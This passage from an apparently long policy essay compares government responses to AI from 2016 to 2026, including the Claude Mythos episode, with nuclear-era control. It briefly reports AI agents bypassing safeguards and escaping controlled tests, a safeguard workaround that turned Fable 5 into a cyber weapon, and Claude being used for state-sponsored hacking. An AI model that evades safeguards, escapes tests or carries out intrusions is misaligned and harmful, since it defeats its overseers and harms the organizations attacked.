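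But the evidence that AlphaGo caused the plan is thin. It comes largely from those two professors, whom The New York Times interviewed but did not name, according to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*. And AI was already part of Chinese industrial policy through a 2015 program called Internet Plus.

The dates suggest that the match had a modest effect. In July 2016, four months after it, the Chinese government announced fifteen scientific "megaprojects" for 2030, and AI wasn't one of them. On 1 September, experts met to begin planning a national AI strategy, according to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016). The Obama administration then published three reports on AI, and in February 2017 China added AI to the megaprojects list. Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* describes the reports as a second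 trigger, because Chinese readers took them as a sign that the United States was about to launch a national AI strategy. Planning had already begun, but the reports may have helped get AI onto the list.

AlphaGo led China to promote AI rather than control it. The country's 2017 plan set output targets, including 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year for the core AI industry by 2030, and Ding found that the main motive was economic benefit. In DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, one translator called the plan a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot". The plan has hardly any of the six markers of nuclear-style control.

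### The chip controls came first

The American chip controls of 7 October 2022 were a security measure from the start. They required licenses to sell China the most advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and officials would normally refuse licenses for Chinese-owned factories above a set technical level. The controls also covered some foreign goods made with American technology, and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the controls by China's use of such chips for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses. The controls meet Floyd's test for securitization because officials acted and gave a threat as the reason.

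No display of AI's power prompted these controls. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that work on them began during the 2020–21 presidential transition and that Biden had approved them by early 2022. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, a much more powerful new chip from the American company Nvidia.

They feared different things. Some told WIRED they had been thinking about artificial general intelligence, others about automated hacking or engineered diseases, and others about hypersonic missiles designed on Chinese supercomputers. WIRED wrote that "the uncertainty itself was cause for alarm". American leaders had reasoned similarly in 1942, when they knew almost nothing about the German bomb program.

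These officials were speaking in 2025 and may have remembered themselves as more farsighted than they were. But the CSET papers date from 2020, and *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan 2022), published on 27 October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, explained that the rules would largely deprive China of the computing power to train AI at scale. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls the controls an act of "bureaucratic foresight".

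In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile tests and large military exercises around the island. A former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" for the controls, though they were not a direct response to it. Biden had approved the controls months earlier, so the exercises can only have sped them up, though a defender of the demonstration thesis might still cite them as a shock. They revealed nothing about AI, but they changed how officials saw a rival's intentions, as the invasion of South Korea had on a much larger scale in 1950.

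The controls were also unusually easy to adopt. The administration used powers that Congress had granted in 2018, so it needed no new law, and a small group of officials did most of the persuading. American companies could still build any AI they liked at home. Nvidia lost growth it might have had in China, and its sales there fell from 21% of its revenue in 2022 to 13% in 2024. But it could bear the loss, because its China sales still almost tripled in dollars over that period and its total revenue grew more than fourfold.

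Of the six markers, the controls partly meet the one for licensing, because they covered exports but not domestic work. They arguably also go some way toward meeting the one for control of key materials, although the government owned none of the chips. So fear of a rival can produce strict controls in peacetime without a demonstration, when those controls mainly restrict the rival.

### What ChatGPT changed

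On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, a program that could answer questions, write essays and produce working computer code. It most surprised people who hadn't followed the field, since an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-3, had been out for two years. But Transformer reports that senior officials in Washington became much more worried about AGI. Many came to believe that it was close, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to build it might dominate the rest.

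In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement was an attempt at macrosecuritization, because it named humanity as the thing to protect. That November the British government held the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a nonbinding declaration acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

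Biden's executive order on AI came out on 30 October 2023, 334 days after ChatGPT. Congress and Truman had taken about as long, 360 days after Hiroshima, to enact the Atomic Energy Act, but the two measures differed in how much control they gave the government. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, which Congress had passed in 1950 in response to the Korean War, to require the developers of the largest new models to tell the government about their training and share the results of their safety tests. It did not require a license to train or release a model, and it let companies own their models and decide what to keep secret.

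ChatGPT therefore looks like a focusing event. It was sudden and public, and it indisputably worked, but it did not plainly threaten anyone's survival. Its clearest effect on security policy may have been to strengthen an existing plan. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned the sale to China of two chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just within the 2022 limits. But ChatGPT may not have influenced the ban, because Nvidia's workaround already gave officials a reason to act.

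### A shared vocabulary

Official language about AI changed more than official powers did. Guo and Zhang measured how much more often than chance other words appear near "safety" in policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The strongest association was with "health" in EU texts, "robustness" in American texts, followed by "reliability", and "stability" in Chinese texts. Guo and Zhang conclude that each government treated the same alarm as a kind of problem its institutions already handled. The EU certified AI as a product, the United States tested it as an engineered system, and China supervised it as a possible source of disorder.

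This helps explain how 28 countries could sign a declaration about catastrophic risks from AI yet have such different policies. It explains less well why none of those policies resembled the Atomic Energy Act. Product safety laws will naturally use the vocabulary of product safety, whatever legislators fear. Guo and Zhang also warn that official texts may not match what agencies do. American officials treated AI much more like a weapon in the chip controls, which belong to a separate body of law.

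### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. Nobody had demonstrated AGI, so the commission was asking Congress to act on a forecast and on fear of a rival, as Bush had asked Roosevelt to do.

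Congress did not take up the idea. In February, Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reported that commissioners were still promoting it, while Congress and the new Trump administration both planned a light-touch approach to AI. The commission had made a securitizing move that its audience had not accepted.

One possible reason is that American companies were already racing one another to AGI with their own money in 2024, whereas nobody else was going to build an atomic bomb for Roosevelt. A member of Congress who wanted to beat China could reasonably think that the country already had its Manhattan Project and that taxpayers didn't need to pay for it. China also didn't seem to be racing to AGI. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and that its government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. But this may matter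 less, because Roosevelt had no evidence of a large German program either.

### DeepSeek and the argument for fewer rules

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. It came close to the best American models at what appeared to be a much lower cost, and anyone could download it and test it. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a single day as investors, worried about profits rather than national survival, wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had expected.

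Some people had been waiting for a Sputnik moment. Before R1 came out, the former State Department official David Wade used the term for an earlier DeepSeek model in *American AI has reached its Sputnik moment*, an article in The Hill.

On the day of R1's release, President Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order. The Republican platform had promised the revocation the previous summer, so R1 can't have caused it. But David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, soon cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke an order that had "hamstrung" American companies in a close race. In July the administration published an AI plan that called for global dominance and the removal of regulatory barriers.

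R1 resembled the Soviet bomb test of 1949 in that each showed a rival had caught up faster than many Americans expected, with a technology the United States already had. Truman responded by expanding a government program, whereas Trump's advisers wanted the government to interfere less. Part of the reason must be that government laboratories built Truman's bombs, while companies were building AI. Truman could go faster only by ordering his laboratories to do more, but many of the AI companies were telling the government that rules slowed them down. Fear of a rival had led the United States to restrict chip exports in 2022, and in 2025 it also became an argument against controls at home.

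In 2025 the Trump administration reversed one of its chip controls. It banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, then in August allowed them in exchange for 15% of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied the president directly.

### An attack that few people saw

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack up to thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. According to Digital Spirits' *Never let a Good Sputnik Moment go to Waste*, the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. A few of the attacks succeeded. Even Anthropic's staff were surprised at how quickly these abilities had developed.

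Digital Spirits calls this a true Sputnik moment and says Washington ignored it. The House of Representatives held a hearing in December, but within weeks of the report the Trump administration had approved selling the H200 to China. The H200 was much better than the H20 and better than any chip Chinese companies made.

The complaint about the chips is fair, but Sputnik is a poor comparison. Anyone with a suitable radio could pick up Sputnik's signal, while the public knew about the espionage campaign only because the company that sold the model had described it. That company also wanted tighter export controls. The campaign caused no blackouts, and Claude sometimes made things up, which spoiled parts of the operation. The Soviet missile test of August 1957 is a closer match, since it mattered militarily but outsiders had only an announcement to go on. The weak response is therefore poor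 evidence that governments would ignore a decisive demonstration. Governments also had less than a year to respond before the larger events of 2026 began.

### Three explanations for one outcome

No government adopted nuclear-style control of AI between 2016 and 2025. The lack of a shock would explain this, but so would private ownership of the technology or the preferences of the people in office. The American record helps a little to distinguish these explanations.

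| What happened | Lack of a shock | Private ownership | Preferences of those in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls in 2022 | Fits badly | Fits partly, since companies lost foreign sales but kept their business | Fits well |
| An order in 2023 that required reports but no licenses | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Revocation of the order in January 2025 | Explains little | Explains little, since the same companies owned AI before and after | Fits well |
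| Looser chip controls later in 2025 | Fits badly, since AI had become more powerful | Fits partly, since Nvidia lobbied hard | Fits well |
| No state takeover under either president | Fits | Fits | Fits less well, since the two disagreed about much else |

Officials' preferences explain the changes best. Evidence of those preferences predates the policies, so we don't have to infer them from the policies themselves, which would be circular. The CSET researchers had published their ideas before taking office, and Trump's party had promised to repeal the order before he won. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, also describes the Trump administration as less aggressive toward China on technology than Biden's. But he adds that China's restrictions on rare earth exports had frightened the Trump administration, so its chip policy reflected Chinese pressure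 as well as its own wishes.

Preferences explain less of what stayed the same. Biden's officials feared AGI and were willing to anger allies and some of the country's most valuable companies, yet they did not try to license frontier models, let alone own them. Either of the other explanations could account for their restraint.

The Chinese record is some evidence against the view that private ownership was a legal obstacle. The Chinese government has been freer than the American one to intervene in private companies, and Ding described it setting up party committees and taking special shares in large technology firms. But it too left most AI development to private companies. Chinese officials have compared AI to electricity and the steam engine, which suggests that they wanted it to spread through the economy. That supports the part of the ownership view that concerns everyday use, but it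 is equally consistent with the demonstration thesis, since nothing had yet shown these officials that AI was more like a bomb.

The explanations also overlap. In *The National Insecurity of AI*, Allison calls nationalizing the leading American companies "sheer fantasy", because Americans distrust their government and politicians depend on money from wealthy people and companies. But he makes an exception for "a major catastrophic failure". On his account, nationalization could become possible if ownership and money were not obstacles, or if a shock overcame them.

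Officials' preferences may also depend on the lack of a shock. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI under Trump, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. A demonstration could have changed policy if he and his colleagues opposed controls because they had seen nothing that convinced them of the danger, but not if they would have opposed controls anyway. Only a more frightening event, while officials who disliked regulation were in office, could show which was true.

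## Whether Claude Mythos was a demonstration event

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The Trump administration had spent the previous year removing rules on AI, so the announcement was a good test of whether a frightening event could change the minds of officials who disliked regulation. Within ten weeks, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, though it let Anthropic restore them eighteen days later.

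The implications of this for the demonstration thesis depend on whether Mythos was a demonstration, judged by what the model showed rather than how the government reacted.

### What Anthropic showed, and to whom

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many of them.

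Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

The announcement surprised most people. Naveen Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, describes finishing a six-month study of AI-assisted hacking that same day and deciding by evening that he had underestimated the threat. The government had more warning because Anthropic had briefed two agencies beforehand. The espionage campaign of November 2025 had also shown where the technology was heading.

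Mythos was only partly public. Anyone could read the announcement, but only about fifty organizations could try the model. For many of the flaws, Anthropic published just a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw by itself. Once the company releases the details of a flaw, anyone can check them against the hash and confirm that Anthropic knew about it in April. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, since they would have helped attackers exploit unrepaired flaws. This suggests that a developer can't fully demonstrate a hacking ability in public without causing some of the harm it is warning about.

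The companies with access had the best evidence that the ability was real. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that defenders such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used the model to find and patch flaws. Everyone else had to trust these companies and Anthropic, which had an interest in selling AI. The serious disagreement was about the consequences. Krishnan thought Mythos would give almost anyone a coercive power that only the strongest governments had previously held. Anthropic expected the same abilities to help defenders at least as much as attackers in the long run.

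Mythos fell furthest short on relevance to survival. Anthropic had reported no harm from it, so the danger to any country was a forecast. For that forecast to come true, somebody would have to obtain a similar model, use it before defenders had finished patching, and damage power, water or hospitals badly enough to threaten the state. Krishnan reports that Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to eighteen months, and that defenders had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws by mid-April. These figures made the forecast reasonable, but a skeptic could still reject it without disputing anything Mythos had done. Krishnan called Mythos a "nuclear moment" but conceded that no such flaw had ever killed people on the scale of a nuclear weapon.

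A more alarming demonstration may have taken place in secret. On 11 June Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. No agency has publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. If it is true, a few officials saw something hard to dispute and plainly relevant to national survival, comparable to the secret atomic test of July 1945.

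Leicht and Phillips-Robins call Mythos a warning shot, which seems right. It was also close to a focusing event. As a demonstration, it fell far short of Hiroshima, but it was much more than a forecast because the model existed and worked.

### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

Officials took Mythos seriously within weeks. At an event on 14 May, Paul Lyons, a senior cyber official at the Pentagon, called it "a watershed moment" and predicted "revolutionary warfare", MeriTalk reported. A White House cyber official at the same event promised closer partnership with AI companies. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further and suggested that companies should have to prove their models safe before release, as drug companies do with new medicines.

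President Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May, but rejected it hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says he reportedly rejected it after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says the draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model. Trump privately signed a weaker version on 2 June.

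The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires agencies to develop a classified way of testing models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

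Ten days later, on 12 June, the government moved from requests to an order. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (a public version with stronger safeguards), for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

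Somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which apparently prompted the directive. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Sacks said the method turned the model into a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow, that it had exposed only a few minor flaws the government already knew about, and that other public models could find them too.

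The directive required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access. It relied on a 2018 export control law, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this use of the law as unprecedented. In three published opinions, the Commerce Department had said that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

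The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the directive a stark contradiction of the June order. Strictly speaking, the two are compatible, because Section 3(c) limits only what that part of the order authorizes, and the Commerce Department relied on a different law. But any company that had read the disclaimer as a promise now knew that it offered little protection.

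### Permission by request

Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied, launching GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", The Decoder reported. OpenAI said publicly that this arrangement should not become the long-term default. The government allowed a general release on 8 July.

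The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic in two steps, letting selected American organizations use Mythos 5 on 26 June and removing the remaining restrictions on both models on 30 June. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026) reports Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's account that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and deal with security risks in its models, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide by 1 July.

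In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it. It was still withholding information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what a developer has to do to satisfy the government, or whether that is the same for every developer.

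The measures that followed in the autumn were public but had little legal content. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", an extreme case of changing official language without changing official powers. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, at least until Trump's science adviser drafts another for Congress.

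That week, executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord describing four layers of safety controls for advanced AI. Trump called it "self-policing and morally binding", according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

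On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, with three other officials as co-leaders. The American Bazaar's account mentions no legal powers or budget. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, the group seems meant only to coordinate existing agencies and to consult companies, consumers and religious groups.

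### Digital nuclear weapons

The two most prominent nuclear comparisons of 2026 came after the June controls, and neither was a call for state ownership. On 30 June, the day the Commerce Department lifted the last restrictions, CIA Director John Ratcliffe spoke at an Amazon conference in Washington. In the prepared text, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), he says that he and the president's advisers had discussed frontier models and that one could fairly call their capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons".

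Ratcliffe made this remark in a speech that was mostly about how the CIA was buying technology from private companies faster. He said that the agency had made nearly 400 acquisitions in six months and couldn't afford to wait for a risk-free approach. Taken alone, the remark sounds like a dramatic securitizing move, but he saw AI's resemblance to nuclear weapons as a reason for the United States to have more AI.

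Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, drew a different lesson in an essay on British foreign policy, published on 6 July in *Britain’s place in the new world order* (Cooper, 2026). Her central warning was "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima before we act" (quoted in The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*). She wanted the United States and China to help set international limits, so the essay was an attempt at macrosecuritization.

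Cooper argued that countries reached agreement on nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima had shown their power. She is right, but her argument overstates how much Hiroshima helped, since the first attempt at international control failed within months. Three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Cooper, the foreign secretary of a close American ally, was still warning of an AI Hiroshima as a future event, which suggests she did not think Mythos had been one.

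### Scoring the American response

The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June meets Floyd's test for securitization, because officials acted and said they did so in response to a threat to national security. But the measures of 2026 were far weaker than nuclear-style securitization.

| Marker | American measures from April to early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy imposed by law | The government classified its own tests of models, but not the companies' research | Barely met |
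| State control of key materials and production | Companies kept their models and data centers | Not met |
| A dedicated agency with legal powers and a budget | Existing agencies did the work, and the Super Intelligence Force had no known powers or budget | Not met |
| Vetting of personnel | No general vetting of AI researchers, though the June directive briefly barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two models | Not met |
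| A ban or license requirement for private work | A license requirement for foreign access to two models, from 12 to 30 June, then informal approval | Partly met for 18 days |
| Emergency-scale public spending | No emergency program | Not met |

The fifth score is the most debatable. It counts only measures with legal force, which excludes OpenAI's agreement to delay GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress argues that this implicit threat turned the voluntary framework into a de facto licensing system, and Rinehart also describes an "ad hoc licensing regime". They are probably right about how companies now behave, because a company that expects the government to block an unapproved model will ask for approval whether or not the law requires it.

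Still, an informal system is weaker than the legal one Congress created in 1946. A court might decide that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers, or a new president might stop making requests. The Atomic Energy Act set legal limits on what companies could do, and changing it took another act of Congress.

### What changed the administration's mind

The best evidence that Mythos changed policy is the difference between the administration's plans before and after it. In March 2026 Trump published a national framework for AI legislation. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists children, creators, free speech, innovation and jobs among its main topics, but doesn't mention testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. By late May a draft order on such testing was awaiting Trump's signature.

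Rinehart repeats a remark from someone who works in national security: "No one cared about AI until Mythos." The chip controls of 2022 show that this is an exaggeration, but it is fairly accurate for policy on releasing models. Rinehart argues that Mythos ended companies' freedom to train, test and release models as they liked. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also treat that summer's policy as a reaction to Mythos. Even Sacks, who usually dismissed such dangers, conceded that this one was "more on the real side".

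The president and the technology's owners stayed the same throughout, so neither can explain the change by itself, and Mythos probably mattered a good deal. The previous year's policy evidently depended partly on officials not having seen anything that worried them enough.

One alternative is that the government was punishing Anthropic. The two had been fighting since February, when they clashed over Anthropic's terms for military use of its models. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first American company to receive that label from it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June directive. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to apply such controls to other models with similar abilities.

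A grudge against Anthropic doesn't explain why the government also restricted OpenAI's new model, even though OpenAI had signed its own agreement to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. Nor does it explain the order of 2 June, which applied to every developer. It may explain why the government compelled Anthropic but only asked OpenAI, though officials might answer that OpenAI agreed when they asked, while Anthropic had refused.

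Companies played an unusual part in spreading the alarm. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say that officials became interested in restrictions after major companies with early access warned that Mythos could endanger critical infrastructure. Officials therefore relied partly on people who had seen evidence that the public had not, much as Roosevelt relied on Vannevar Bush. Relying on them worked because the executive branch could act alone. Congress, where members need to know that others are worried too, passed no comparable law, and several senators wrote to ask what was in the framework.

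The government was also unprepared. Krishnan wrote in April that the United States had no plan for a model like Mythos, and Just Security points out that Trump had scrapped a Biden-era scheme for collecting the results of companies' safety tests. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window opened when no proposal was ready. Officials used the powers they already had. Export control law was available, so they treated conversations with a chatbot as exports. Truman also relied on existing powers after the Soviet test of 1949, when he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb but did not rearm until the Korean War.

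Mythos may only have brought these restrictions forward. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find some of the same flaws, another company's model would probably have frightened officials before long. The House had already voted in January to extend export controls to remote access, although the bill was still pending in June. But nobody has produced an earlier government plan for reviewing models before release that matches what happened that summer, so the evidence that Mythos only sped up the restrictions is weaker than the similar evidence for Sputnik.

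The accord and the Super Intelligence Force are harder to credit to Mythos, because they followed reports that AI agents had bypassed safeguards and escaped from controlled tests. Those reports gave companies and officials a new reason to act. Trump still opposed efforts to slow AI development, arguing that China would benefit, so he had not become cautious about AI in general.

### A proof and a code

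Two results in November were much easier for outsiders to check. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

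On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems. An internal Claude model found the results, and computers have checked the proofs.

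| Property | Mythos in April | Riemann hypothesis | Lattice cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes, for most people | Yes | Yes |
| Public | The announcement, but not the model | Yes | Yes |
| Hard to dispute | Yes for those with access, less so for others | Yes | Yes |
| Plainly relevant to survival | No, the danger was a forecast | No | No |

The proof was a greater intellectual feat than Deep Blue's victory at chess, but like that victory, it threatened no state. One could reasonably argue that an AI able to settle a question mathematicians had failed to answer for more than 160 years will soon be able to do dangerous things too. That argument may be correct, but it is a forecast, and legislators would have to be persuaded of it.

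The lattice results bear more directly on national security. The attack did not break the encryption that governments are now adopting. If it had done so, it might have had all four properties. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the two main American standards remain unbroken, though it expects the attack to improve. On 3 December the US standards agency said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (December 2026) that it was still confident in the standards.

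That week, American officials did urge a faster move away from current encryption. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026), they were responding to separate, unpublished discoveries and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". As with Mythos, officials acted on evidence that the public couldn't examine. By 5 December the proof was fifteen days old and the lattice papers five days old, so any larger effect on policy would hardly have had time to appear.

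### Takeover or licensing

The American response looks much more like the licensing and partnership that some predicted after a large AI shock than the state takeover that others predicted. Companies kept their models and data centers. The government tested models and influenced when companies released them, but did not try to build its own. In May, the month before the Commerce Department's directive, the Pentagon announced agreements to use eight companies' AI on its classified networks. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos against foreign targets while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court.

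The withdrawal of Fable 5 also shows how everyday use can get in the way of strict control. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, which is why an order about foreigners became a ban on everyone. The Atomic Energy Commission could restrict plutonium without cutting off a user base like that. The ban quickly affected allies too. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days, and the defenders of allied countries' networks lost a tool for finding flaws. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban might shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Widespread use may not be the only reason the controls were lifted, since Anthropic also made concessions.

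The partnership was lopsided, though. The companies owned the technology, but the government increasingly decided who could use it and when. A presidential memorandum of 5 June told security agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company could switch off an AI system that the armed forces depended on. A week later, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off America's allies in just this way. The ownership view predicts that the government will require a license to release a model. The government created something close to that requirement, but without the published rules or right of appeal that would normally come with it.

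Some companies wanted a more formal version. Two days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by outside experts and for government power to block any model the testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favoritism. This suggests that owners may accept a license if their rivals also need one, though they have much more reason to resist losing their business.

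The ownership view was less accurate in predicting that countries without frontier companies would be more willing to ban private frontier models. In June the governments that lost access to Mythos mostly wanted it back. They had a defensive use for it, and banning an American model at home would not have protected them from someone using it abroad. Some European politicians concluded that they should depend less on American technology, which is a reason to build their own frontier models.

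None of this refutes the strong form of the demonstration thesis, which predicts a takeover only after a decisive shock. Mythos lacked at least one of the four properties and only partly had another. But the episode does count against the broader claim that governments will leave AI companies alone until a catastrophe occurs, since the US government blocked two models in June 2026 because of what somebody might do with them.

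Mythos was also an easy case for licensing. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that software companies can repair many flaws with a few weeks' warning, so a short delay helps a lot. Vaccines and protective equipment against an engineered disease take much longer to prepare. And once a company has published a model's weights, the government can't use licensing to withdraw them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect that in such cases the government might turn to its intelligence agencies or the military, which prefer secrecy and central control. If licensing could no longer reduce the danger by much, officials would have a stronger reason to consider a takeover, even if the companies and their customers were the same.

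## Whether 2026 is too early to judge

By early December 2026, the US government had had eight months to respond to Mythos. Congress took almost twelve months after Hiroshima to pass the Atomic Energy Act, and the government already owned the industry it was regulating. The weak controls on AI may mean that governments see AI differently from the bomb, or only that they haven't finished reacting. The comparison depends a lot on which event we count from.

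### Where to start counting

| From | To | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | Manhattan Engineer District, August 1942 | 3 years 8 months |
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | 7 years 8 months |
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | 12 months |
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | December 2026 | About 6 years 6 months |
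| ChatGPT, November 2022 | December 2026 | 4 years |
| Mythos, April 2026 | December 2026 | 8 months |

If GPT-3 was AI's equivalent of the discovery of fission, December 2026 corresponds to about June 1945. By then the US government had spent most of $2 billion on the bomb and met four of the six markers, so today's governments look very late. If ChatGPT was the equivalent, December 2026 corresponds to December 1942, when Roosevelt approved the full-scale plants. If Mythos was, it corresponds to August 1939, when Einstein signed his letter and the US government had done almost nothing. But Mythos could also be compared with Hiroshima, in which case December 2026 corresponds to early April 1946, two months before the Senate approved McMahon's bill.

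None of these matches is clearly right. GPT-3 seems the worst, because physicists in several countries saw what fission might mean within months, while few people outside AI research noticed GPT-3. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI's present stage with the period that began in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" and Szilárd thought of the chain reaction. But it also says that corporations are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects", which sounds more like 1942. Both comparisons can hold, because companies built AI's equivalent of the Manhattan Project's plants before anyone had demonstrated an equivalent of the bomb.

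What we can infer from the six markers depends on which year in nuclear history we compare with 2026. In 1939 the absence of controls meant very little, since the first grant, of $6,000, was still months away. By late 1942 an observer should have expected money, vetting and a dedicated agency, but no new law until the end of 1946. So the low American score on AI is unremarkable if 2026 is comparable to 1939, but strong evidence against nuclear-style securitization if it is comparable to the end of 1946.

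An outsider in 1942 would also have misjudged the extent of official control, because the Army was hiding the project. A government would find it harder to hide a takeover of companies with hundreds of millions of customers. It could more easily hide new secrecy rules or security arrangements, so the public record probably understates official control a little.

### Four quiet years

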